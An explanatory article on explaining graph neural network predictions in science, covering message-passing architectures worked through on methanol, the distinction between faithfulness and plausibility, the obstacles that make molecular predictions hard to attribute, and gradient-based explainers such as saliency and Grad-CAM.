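# Explaining the predictions of graph neural networks in science: why it is hard, which methods exist and how their faithfulness is tested

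## How a graph neural network makes a prediction, and what counts as explaining it

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. Molecules, crystals, protein interactions and brain networks all fit this form well, and GNNs have therefore become a common tool for prediction in the sciences. A trained GNN returns a number or a class without an explanation, so researchers have built methods to identify the atoms, bonds or larger patterns behind an output. According to *GNN Explainers 2.0*, a 2026 conference tutorial by Khan, Ke and colleagues, this work began in 2019 with a method named GNNExplainer and has since produced dozens of others. Whether any of them succeeds depends on what the network computed, which one can follow by hand for a small molecule.

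### A molecule as a graph

Methanol, CH₃OH, has six atoms. In the online textbook chapter *Graph Neural Networks*, atoms 1, 2 and 3 are the hydrogens on the carbon, 4 is the carbon, 5 is the oxygen and 6 is the hydrogen on the oxygen. Each atom becomes a node and each covalent bond an edge. The input consists of two arrays. The first gives every node a feature vector with a single 1 that marks the element: (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for hydrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen. The second is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in row *i* and column *j* when atoms *i* and *j* share a bond. The row for carbon, atom 4, is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.

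Models used in practice have richer features. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) describes each atom by its element, atomic number, hybridization and hydrogen count, and by whether it is aromatic, donates electrons or accepts them. Each edge has a bond type (single, double, triple or aromatic) and, in some versions, the distance between the atoms.

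Representing a molecule as a graph is a choice. The chemistry primer *Graph Data Modeling* (2025) points out that a molecule is an object in three-dimensional space and that the graph is an abstraction chemists find useful. The choice of graph limits what an explanation can include. Gilmer and colleagues tried representing hydrogens as a count on the heavier atom and as separate nodes, which slowed training roughly tenfold. When hydrogens are only counted, no explanation can single out methanol's hydroxyl hydrogen, because the graph has no node for it. Leaving out geometry also makes predictions less accurate. Gilmer and colleagues tested their networks on QM9, a set of about 130,000 small organic molecules with 13 simulated properties each. Their best networks reached chemical accuracy, an error target set by chemists, on 11 properties when given distances but on only 5 when given bonds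 alone, and even the bonds-only networks used a partial-charge feature taken from the simulation.

### Message passing and readout

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models follow one scheme. Let $h_v^{(t)}$ be the vector that node $v$ holds after $t$ layers, starting from its features. Let $N(v)$ be its neighbors and $e_{vw}$ the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. One layer of message passing computes

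$$m_v^{(t+1)} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_w^{(t)}, e_{vw}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t+1)} = U_t\big(h_v^{(t)}, m_v^{(t+1)}\big).$$

The message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$ contain the trained weights, and every node uses the same ones. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, renumbering the atoms does not change the prediction. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) traces both the strengths of GNNs and their characteristic failures to shared weights and independence from node order.

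Three versions of the update recur throughout the literature on explanation. The simplest is the graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, which adds up the neighbors' vectors:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(k)}\big)\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or trained number that sets how much the node's own vector counts. With $\epsilon = 0$ and the MLP left out, the sums for methanol are easy to check:

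| Atom | Features (C, H, O) | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (H on carbon) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 4, 1) |
| 4 (C) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 1) | (5, 7, 2) |
| 5 (O) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 5, 3) |
| 6 (H on oxygen) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, scales each term by the number of neighbors at both ends. For a single node their matrix formula comes to

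$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\, \tilde d_u}}\; W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big),$$

where $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbors of $v$ plus one, $W$ is a trained matrix and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as max(0, *x*). In methanol the carbon has $\tilde d = 5$, the oxygen 3 and each hydrogen 2. The oxygen therefore enters the carbon's update with weight 1/√15, about 0.26, and each hydrogen with 1/√10, about 0.32. These weights follow from the shape of the graph alone, and training does not touch them.

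In the graph attention network (GAT) the weights do depend on training. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score for each pair of neighbors and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(q^\top [W h_v \,\|\, W h_u]\big), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{w \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \exp(s_{vw})}, \qquad h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \alpha_{vu} W h_u\Big).$$

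Here $q$ is a trained vector, the double bar joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. In the first layer, the carbon's three hydrogens have the same features, so they receive the same attention.

The methanol table also shows how far information travels. After one layer, the hydrogens on the carbon have a 0 in the oxygen column, and the 1 arrives only with the second layer. In general, *k* layers carry information across *k* bonds, so a node's vector can depend only on its *k*-hop neighborhood. If a network takes its output from one node, any attribution to an atom outside that neighborhood is therefore wrong. (Some designs deliberately remove this limit. Gilmer and colleagues added a "master" node with an edge to every atom, which cut the average error of their models without distance information from 3.47 to 2.62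 times chemical accuracy.) The table's entries count the routes by which information reaches a node, so they can exceed the number of atoms of an element. Methanol has one carbon, but after two layers the hydrogens on it have a 2 in the carbon column because the carbon's vector reached them along two routes.

How the layer combines neighbors also determines what the network can respond to. Xu and colleagues show that a sum preserves how many neighbors of each kind a node has, a mean preserves only their proportions, and a maximum preserves only which kinds are present. They also prove that, even with a sum, no network of this family can separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a classical procedure that repeatedly relabels nodes by their neighbors' labels, fails to separate. For example, the test cannot separate a ring of six identical nodes from a pair of separate three-node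 rings, because every node in both has two neighbors that look just like itself. If the atom features do not encode ring size, such a network cannot tell these two graphs apart, and any explanation that depends on it doing so is unfaithful.

To predict a property of the whole molecule, the network needs a readout, an operation that combines all node vectors into one prediction:

$$\hat y = R\big(\{h_v^{(T)} : v \in G\}\big).$$

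The readout must also ignore the order of the atoms. The model in the textbook chapter predicts solubility by averaging the node vectors after four GCN layers and feeding the average to a small ordinary neural network. The model of Xu and colleagues sums the node vectors at every layer and concatenates the sums. One older model in Gilmer's collection computes a number from each final node vector and adds up the numbers. These numbers are not quite attributions to individual atoms, because by the last layer each atom's vector also contains information from its neighbors. In methanol, for example, the carbon's number reflects the oxygen as well.

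### What an explanation can be about

An explainer is a procedure that takes a trained network and an input and returns an explanation. The explanation is often an attribution, a score for each node, edge or feature that measures how much it contributed to the prediction. It can also be an explanation subgraph, the part of the input graph that the explainer identifies as responsible for the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the graph that changes the prediction.

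All of these can concern a single prediction. A chemist may ask why the network classed a particular molecule as a mutagen, a substance that damages DNA, and Khan and colleagues call the answer an instance-level explanation. A model-level explanation describes which patterns lead the network to that class in general. The two can differ. A nitro group may account for the classification of one molecule while fused rings account for most of the others, so a rule that summarizes the whole model well may not apply to the molecule the chemist is studying.

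Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation is produced for a network that was trained without regard to explaining it, while a self-explaining network outputs an explanation together with its prediction. Khan and colleagues count the GAT as self-explaining because it produces attention weights with every output, and Veličković and colleagues themselves suggested that analyzing the weights might help interpretation. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, and they cite work that casts doubt on attention in particular. For graphs, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explaining designs and found limitations in both the networks and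 the measures of faithfulness.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

They were checking faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computed. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what an expert expects, whether or not the network worked that way. Jacovi and Goldberg sharply distinguished the two because authors kept confusing them. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. An unfaithful explanation is worse if the judge finds it convincing.

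They also describe a hypothetical system to show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal that the model was right, even though the highlights would have no connection to the model's computation. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of the explanation or human-made answer keys. Someone who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

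Researchers have often tested explainers on graphs by planting a known pattern in synthetic graphs and checking whether the explainer finds it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) objects that the network may have picked up something other than the planted pattern, and that an explanation should then report what the network picked up. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility. It introduces a model, AMIGA, whose reported contributions add up exactly to its output score, and treats that identity as faithfulness. It measures plausibility by how well the node scores rank the nodes of a known pattern above the rest (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). On one dataset AMIGA scored 1.00, while integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, scored 0.22 on a GIN. The plausibility score doesn't show whether integrated gradients misreported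 the GIN or correctly reported that the GIN used other nodes to make its predictions.

An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so it will depart from that computation on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for measuring how faithful an explanation is, instead of classing it as faithful or unfaithful. For graphs, the usual measures are sufficiency and necessity. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes sufficiency as the change in the prediction after one perturbs the rest of the graph, and necessity as the change after one perturbs the explanation itself.

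### Why scientists need the faithful kind

One reason to want a faithful explanation is debugging. Suppose that most of the toxic molecules in a training set come from a single chemical series and all carry the same harmless side chain. A network can score well by detecting the side chain. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset without being its cause. A faithful explanation would mark the side chain, and the chemist would know to distrust the model on new series. An explainer biased toward what chemists expect would mark the known toxic group instead and hide the fault.

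The other reason to want a faithful explanation is discovery. It might show the expert something new, whereas a merely plausible explanation can only repeat what the expert already believed. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines how much such a finding is worth. Scientists reason that if the model predicts the phenomenon accurately and the explanation describes the model accurately, then the explanation describes the phenomenon. Oh and Jin reject that conclusion. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match nature's outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measure takes nature's mechanism as an input, so even perfect scores on both would not establish that the explanation describes the phenomenon.

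For Oh and Jin, reliable tracking is enough for knowledge of the prediction itself, but not for claims about mechanism. This seems right, because two different computations can agree on every case anyone has measured. They still allow a model to support a candidate hypothesis about the mechanism, but only once researchers have checked the hypothesis against prior theory, compared it with systems whose structure they know, or tested it in an experiment. Faithfulness is therefore necessary for learning about nature through a model, but far from sufficient.

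### Two networks on three atoms

A very small case makes these distinctions concrete. Atoms *a* and *b* share a bond, and a third atom, *c*, has a bond only to *b*, so the graph is the chain *a*–*b*–*c*. Each atom has a single feature, 0 or 1, and its letter also stands for that value. The network has one sum layer with $\epsilon = 0$ and takes its output from atom *a* alone. The layer therefore passes $a + b$ to the MLP, and two choices of MLP give two rules:

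$$\text{AND:}\quad f = \max(0,\; a + b - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{OR:}\quad f = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Both are small but otherwise ordinary GINs. The AND rule equals max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which takes one unit of the form max(0, *x*). The OR rule equals 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*), which takes one such unit and a linear output.

| *a* | *b* | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
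| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Atom *c* has no influence under either rule, because it sits two bonds from *a* and the network has one layer. This example also shows Oh and Jin's gap. If nature followed the product *ab*, the AND network would predict every measurement correctly when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, but it would still compute a different function. At *a* = *b* = ½, the product is ¼ and the network gives 0.

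When *a* = *b* = 1, both networks output 1 from the same graph. Under AND that output requires both atoms, while under OR either one is enough. A faithful explanation has to leave out *c* in both cases and show how the two networks differ, though the difference can't be seen from this one input and output. Expert expectation doesn't help, because a chemist who believes that *a* and *b* act only together would approve the same picture for both networks and be wrong about the OR network.

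## Why these predictions are hard to explain

Telling the AND network from the OR network is difficult even with three atoms and one layer. Networks used in research have more layers, larger graphs and training data that was not collected with explanation in mind, and each of these differences makes their predictions harder to explain.

### Layers mix information

After two sum layers, atom 1 of methanol (a hydrogen on the carbon) has the vector (2, 4, 1), whose entries sum to seven, one for each route to the atom. Only one of these routes stays at atom 1 in both layers. A score for the atom's final vector therefore mostly reflects other atoms, and more layers make this worse. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) lists this dependence on distant neighbors among the difficulties specific to graph models.

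Following the routes only partly explains a prediction. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He and Mishne (2025) write the output of a network without nonlinear functions as an exact sum over such routes. The two routes from the carbon to atom 1 use the same bond, one in the first layer and the other in the second, so a single score for the bond combines its roles in both layers. Nonlinear units complicate the sum because removing an edge can switch units on or off elsewhere in the network. A unit that is off also has a gradient of zero, which hides any effect an edge would have if the unit were on.

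Mixing also affects networks that output their own explanations. Many of them compute an edge's score from node vectors that have already been through message passing, so the score depends on the edge's surroundings and can be high because of them. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed such networks their own explanations and got different edge scores back, although the weights had not changed. On synthetic graphs with planted patterns, the scores changed mainly for edges outside the pattern. When they pushed one network hard toward short explanations, the scores of edges inside the pattern also became sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%.

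Gradient methods also have trouble explaining many nodes at once. If nodes 2 and 3 share neighbor 1, computing gradients for both predictions together gives node 1 a single merged score. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the gradient-mixing problem. To avoid it, gradient methods have to handle one node at a time, which is slow on a large graph.

### Parts act jointly

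Take the chain *a*–*b*–*c* again, with *a* = *b* = 1, so that both networks output 1. There are several reasonable ways to measure the importance of atom *a*, and they disagree:

| Measure of the importance of *a* | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when *a* goes from 1 to 0 while *b* stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in output when *a* goes from 0 to 1 while *b* stays at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | ½ | ½ |

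The first measure gives *a* a score of 1 under AND and 0 under OR, and the second gives the reverse. The gradient matches the first measure: it is 1 under AND and 0 under OR, where the output is already at its maximum. The first measure's scores for the two atoms sum to 2 under AND and 0 under OR, although the output is 1 in both cases. Averaging the two measures corrects the sum but gives every atom ½ under both rules, so the scores no longer distinguish the two networks.

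*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general result of this kind for methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). If the class of models is flexible enough, then for any score a feature could get and any way the output could respond to small changes in that feature, some model in the class has both. Someone who sees only the score can then do no better than guess whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that scores mislead this badly on typical trained networks.

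Reporting a subgraph instead of scores does not solve the problem. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) calls a subgraph important if keeping only that part barely changes the prediction and removing it changes the prediction drastically. Atom *a* alone passes only the removal test if the network requires both *a* and *b* (AND), and only the keeping test if either atom is enough (OR). The pair {*a*, *b*} passes both tests under both rules, so two networks that compute different things get the same explanation subgraph, which does not show which rule the network uses.

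Chemistry has many such OR rules. For example, a molecule with one chlorine and one fluorine atom contains a halogen, and deleting either atom should not change that.

### Absences, counts and global properties

A network may class a molecule as harmless because it has no nitro group. No set of atoms in the molecule can show this reason, because the relevant atoms are missing. An explainer that has to return a subgraph will still mark some atoms. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, a benchmark for molecular explanations, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) expect an explainer to single out no atom in such molecules.

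A network can base a prediction on the absence of one pattern even when the graph contains another that was planted to explain its class. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes this pitfall, which Faber and colleagues identified in 2021. In the example, graphs of class 0 contain motif A and graphs of class 1 contain motif B, but a network can predict class 1 when it detects motif B and class 0 otherwise. Motif A then doesn't affect any prediction, although the benchmark treats it as the correct explanation for class 0.

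*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* gives a cleaner example with two rules that a GNN can compute, "the graph has an edge" and "no node is isolated". A triangle satisfies both. For this and every other graph that satisfies both rules, the smallest subgraph that still gets a yes is a single edge under either rule, so it doesn't show which rule the GNN computes. A different problem arises in a graph of three nodes with one edge between the first two. This graph fails the second rule because the third node is isolated. But any node is isolated when taken alone, so each of the first two nodes is as good a "smallest explanation" of the failure as the third.

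Predictions that depend on counts are similarly hard to explain. In *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting*, Ghosh (2026) gives the example of a classification that might be explained by "having at least 3 violinist friends". If someone has five such friends, removing any one of them doesn't change the classification, and a subgraph with three of them wrongly suggests that those three were special. Ghosh instead states the property as a logical formula and asks how likely a graph with that property is to get the classification. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that an explanation can involve a property of the whole graph. For example, a street may be congested because it is the only link between two parts of a city, and marking the street doesn't show that no other street connects them.

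### Many explanations for one prediction

If a model predicts by the rule "the graph has an edge", a graph with ten edges has ten equally small explanations, one for each edge. Each edge is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, because removing it leaves nine others. If an explainer returns one of the ten, the choice is arbitrary and may change from run to run.

In trained networks too, a single prediction can have several separate explanations. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces an explainer of that name, searched repeatedly for explanations that shared nothing with those already found. About half of the 300 nodes it examined had between 2 and 10 such explanations, each enough to lead the network to the same decision. Multiple explanations occurred in every type of network it tested. Partly overlapping explanations are probably far more numerous.

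Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, studied the opposite question of how much the input can change before the network responds. They used metamers, which are inputs that look different but produce nearly the same internal activations. Earlier work on image and speech networks had found metamers that people could not recognize. To make one for a graph, Xu, Jiang and colleagues kept the edges, replaced the node features with random values and adjusted those values step by step until the activations of a chosen layer matched the originals. They did this for six architectures on five citation and web graphs, where the task is to classify each node.

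The next table gives their results for four of the networks on two citation graphs, Cora and PubMed. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the original and the new features (100% means they point in the same direction). Agreement is the share of nodes that kept their predicted class. Graphormer is a graph network based on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

| Network | Cora: similarity | Cora: agreement | PubMed: similarity | PubMed: agreement |
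|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.4% | 96.4% | 22.2% | 99.9% |
| GIN | 10.4% | 97.1% | 19.3% | 99.8% |
| GAT | 15.0% | 95.0% | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| Graphormer | 14.8% | 94.6% | 42.7% | 99.8% |

The three-atom chain shows the cause. The layer passes on only *a* + *b*, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are metamers, because nothing after the sum can separate them. In general, if a node has *d* features and the layer responds to only *r* independent combinations of them, the features can change in *d* − *r* directions with almost no effect. Units of the form max(0, *x*) add such directions by turning every negative number into zero. Widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 units made the networks less invariant, as did adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed inputs.

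An attribution to a node's features therefore describes only one of many inputs that the network treats alike. It is unclear how far this applies to chemistry, because the study used no molecules and measured difference by cosine similarity without asking people to compare the graphs. Xu, Jiang and colleagues also got a different result when they varied the edges for a GCN and a related network, ChebNet. The resulting graphs were nearly identical in structure to the originals, yet only about 80% of predictions stayed the same. They conclude that these models have no structural metamers, although their abstract mentions differences in structure. That conclusion is too strong in general, because some pairs of molecules are exact structural metamers for any standard message-passing network.

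### No blank atom and no safe deletion

Measuring what a part of the input contributes requires comparing the input with a version that lacks that part. This is harder for a molecule than for an image, which is still an image after a patch is blurred. An atom's features mark one element out of a list. Carbon is (1, 0, 0) in the methanol example, and neither (½, 0, 0) nor (0, 0, 0) represents any element.

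Integrated gradients gives scores that add up to the difference between the network's output for the molecule and its output for a reference input. If a network outputs 0.90 for an all-zero input and 0.95 for the real molecule, the scores explain only the remaining 0.05. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) encountered this problem and solved it by changing the training data. Of every 99 training examples, 33 were real molecules, 33 were all-zero inputs with the label 1 and 33 were all-zero inputs with the label 0, so the network learned to output 0.5 for an all-zero input. The drawbacks are that two thirds of the training examples were not molecules and that the method explains a network altered to make it explainable.

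A related problem is that deleting part of a molecule can leave a chemically unrealistic graph. Removing the oxygen from methanol, for example, leaves a CH₃ fragment and a lone hydrogen, which is unlike any stable molecule in a training set. *Deep Learning on Attributed Graphs* (2019) notes that adding or removing a single edge, or changing one atom's type, can make a molecule chemically invalid. The network still returns a number for such an off-distribution graph, but its training did not determine what that number should be. If the output changes, the deleted atom may have mattered, or the network may have reacted to the unfamiliar graph.

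Even the meaning of deleting an edge can be unclear. In a GCN, removing one carbon–hydrogen bond from methanol blocks the message along that bond, but it also raises the oxygen's weight in the carbon's update from 0.26 to 0.29. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes this removal from blocking only the message.

Chemical rules can keep the altered graphs realistic, but they limit which changes can be tested. *MPGE* (2026), a molecular explainer, cuts only single bonds outside rings, fills the open positions with hydrogens and discards any fragment that fails a standard validity check. It can therefore remove a side chain, but not one atom of a benzene ring. A chemically valid fragment can still be unlike the training molecules, and *MPGE* does not claim to prevent this.

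### Motifs the network cannot detect

Decalin and bicyclopentyl both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Each has two junction carbons that share a bond, and two chains of four CH₂ groups. In decalin both chains run from one junction to the other, forming two six-atom rings, while in bicyclopentyl each chain returns to the junction it started from, forming two five-atom rings. The two junctions have identical surroundings and so get identical vectors, which means message passing cannot distinguish which junction a chain ends at. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, uses this pair to show that if the two molecules have different labels, a message-passing network cannot classify both correctly, whatever its weights. Dodecahedrane and decaprismane, two cage molecules with the formula C₂₀H₂₀, are another such pair.

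This is a case of the Weisfeiler-Lehman limit, which affects many motifs that chemists care about. According to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), message passing cannot determine the length of the shortest cycle or the total number of cycles. It also cannot count any connected pattern of three or more nodes, except stars (a center with its neighbors).

*1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) reports, however, that among random graphs, the proportion that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test cannot identify approaches zero as the graphs grow. Molecules aren't random graphs, but a dataset of them may still contain few pairs that the test cannot tell apart. A network can then score well without detecting the motif that defines the label. This complicates explanation, because the network must be using a proxy, some other feature that differs between the classes.

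For example, a network with a sum readout can count the rings in a connected molecule without detecting any of them. The number of rings, as chemists count them, equals bonds minus atoms plus one, which the network can compute from how many neighbors each atom has. Decalin has 11 bonds between its 10 carbons, so it has two rings, and so does bicyclopentyl. (Decalin has three cycles, because the outer loop of ten atoms is also a cycle.) The formula does not help the network judge ring size.

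The scores that Proszewska and colleagues report for a GIN fit this account. It scored 99.5 out of 100 at recognizing molecules with more than four rings, but only 70.0 at recognizing those with a ring of more than six atoms. These scores don't prove that the GIN used the formula. If it did, an explanation that highlights the rings would seem right to a chemist but misrepresent how the network made its prediction.

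### Difficulties that come from the science

In most scientific problems, nobody knows the true cause well enough to check an explanation against it. MUTAG, a set of about 200 molecules labeled for mutagenicity, is a standard test for explainers. Researchers often treat the nitro group as the correct explanation, but Proszewska and colleagues caution that the experimental labels may also depend on subtler factors.

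Small datasets also contain motifs that tend to occur together. Suppose that every molecule with a certain ring also has a certain side chain. A network can then rely on either one with equal accuracy, and retraining it from a different random start can change which one it uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such correlated features can be both faithful to each network and the same for all of them. The only alternative is an incomplete ranking that leaves the two features tied. The paper's author formalized the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

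Biased data offer shortcuts as well. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) compares them to those used by Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was relying on the questioner's facial expressions, and failed when it couldn't see the face. Scientific datasets contain similar cues. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) guessed which chemist had made a molecule, then used that guess to predict whether the molecule is active against a protein. This worked about as well as a simple baseline that used the molecule's structure. The problem varies between datasets. *Clever Materials* (2026) found that similar proxies were competitive for classifying the efficiency of perovskite solar cells but nearly useless for battery capacity.

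A shortcut like the chemist's identity is also hard to explain because it has no location in the molecule. A network that relies on a laboratory's style responds to many ordinary chemical groups that the laboratory favors. A faithful attribution would mark those groups, so it would look like normal chemistry.

Many scientific targets, such as solubility and energy, are continuous, but much of the terminology used for explanations assumes classes. "A small change that changes the prediction" is clear when a molecule goes from toxic to harmless. Almost any change alters a predicted energy, however, so someone has to choose how large a difference counts. It is also impossible for a small subgraph to be sufficient to reproduce a molecule's total energy, because every atom contributes to it. A chemist who asks why a predicted solubility is low also has to say what it is low compared with, because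 different comparisons can lead to different explanations.

Predictions can also depend on geometric quantities, such as angles, that the graph may not represent. *Directional Message Passing for Molecular Graphs* (2020) notes that a standard network given the distances between atoms up to 2.5 ångströms apart can confuse one six-atom ring with two three-atom rings. Adding the directions of the bonds lets the network distinguish them. But a score for an atom or a bond can't show how much an angle contributed to the prediction. Geometric quantities also don't vary independently. Widening the angle in a water molecule while keeping both bond lengths fixed moves the two hydrogens apart, so one cannot test the angle and that distance separately.

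### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a chemist expects a nitro group to be the reason for a toxicity prediction, and the explainer marks a side chain. At least three different things may have gone wrong:

| What went wrong | What the network used | What makes the molecule toxic | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer erred | Nitro group | Nitro group | The explainer |
| The network learned a shortcut | Side chain | Nitro group | The data or the network |
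| The chemist's expectation was wrong | Side chain | Side chain | The chemist's hypothesis |

The chemist sees the same picture in every row. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) make this point about the first two rows in *WOMBAT*. They set a network's weights by hand so that they know what it uses.

An explanation that looks wrong is sometimes correct and reveals a flaw in the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, applied the method to a molecular network and found identical scores for atoms that had different neighbors. The paper traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. All atoms of the same element with the same numbers and types of bonds therefore contributed identically to the network's predictions, as the scores indicated.

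Researchers can be wrong about which pattern a network uses even in a synthetic test where they planted the pattern themselves. A popular pattern is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. Himmelhuber (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. An explainer that marks only the triangle would score lower when compared with the planted house, although the triangle was enough for the network. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that when several reasons are valid, a trained network may use just one.

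Telling the three failures apart requires both new predictions from the network and toxicity measurements. To check whether the explanation is wrong, the chemist can run the network on real molecules that have either the side chain or the nitro group, but not both. Real molecules avoid the invalid graphs that deletion creates, though they may differ in other ways as well. If the predictions follow the side chain, the explanation was right about the network. Only measuring the toxicity of such molecules can show whether the side chain is a shortcut or a discovery. If the two groups always occur together in the dataset, someone has to synthesize the missing molecules first.

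## Methods that trace the output back through the network

The software that trains a GNN computes how the network's error changes with each weight. It can also compute how an output changes with each input feature, and the earliest explainers for graphs rely on this. They work back from the output layer by layer to give each atom or edge a score. They need access to the network's weights but no further training.

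### Saliency and input times gradient

Saliency scores an atom by how steeply the output rises with its features. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it from image networks to molecules:

$$S_n = \Big\lVert \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_n}\Big) \Big\rVert$$

Here $x_n$ is the feature vector of atom *n*, and $y^c$ is the network's score for class *c* before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The maximum discards features whose increase would lower the class score. One forward and one backward pass give the importance scores of all atoms. The method assumes that the response to a tiny change shows how much a feature matters, but a tiny change to an element has no chemical meaning. For methanol's carbon, for example, the gradient includes how the class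 score would change if the carbon became slightly more like hydrogen.

Input times gradient removes that slope, because it multiplies each slope by the feature's own value, and the carbon's hydrogen entry is 0:

$$G_n = \sum_j x_{nj}\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{nj}}$$

This takes the same amount of computation. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the output. They also do so in a network built from max(0, *x*) units without constants, because such a network acts as a linear map around any one input. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, caution that even when the sum is exact, the weights of that local map do not, in general, show which patterns the network has learned to respond to.

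Most networks do have constants, and then the scores do not add up to the output. In the three-atom example with *a* = *b* = 1, they add up to 2 for the AND network and to 0 for the OR network, although both networks output 1. The OR network's unit switches off once *a* + *b* reaches 1. Beyond that point the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and the atoms that raised the output score zero, an effect called saturation.

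*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates saturation with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) at *x* = 2, which is the OR network with *x* in place of *a* + *b*. The paper requires attribution methods to satisfy sensitivity, meaning that if an input and a reference differ in one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients violate this requirement. A molecule with two groups that are each enough to make it toxic can saturate a trained network in the same way. Matuszek and colleagues report that saliency and input times gradient both returned empty explanations on one of their hand-set molecular networks. They also warn that a readout that takes the maximum over atoms hampers gradient methods. Such a readout passes the gradient only to the atom with the largest value, so a second copy of the same group gets none.

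### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores the vectors inside the network instead of the input features. Let $h_{nk}$ be entry *k* of atom *n*'s vector at some layer, in a molecule with *N* atoms. Pope and colleagues compute a weight for each entry by averaging its gradient over the atoms, and then apply that weight to every atom:

$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{nk}}, \qquad C_n = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \beta_k\, h_{nk}\Big)$$

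Grad-CAM again takes one forward and one backward pass. An older version, class activation mapping (CAM), needs no gradient but works only if the network averages the final node vectors and feeds the average directly into a linear classifier. In that design, the last-layer scores of the two methods agree up to a factor of *N*, and Grad-CAM's scores add up to the class score if the outer maximum is left out.

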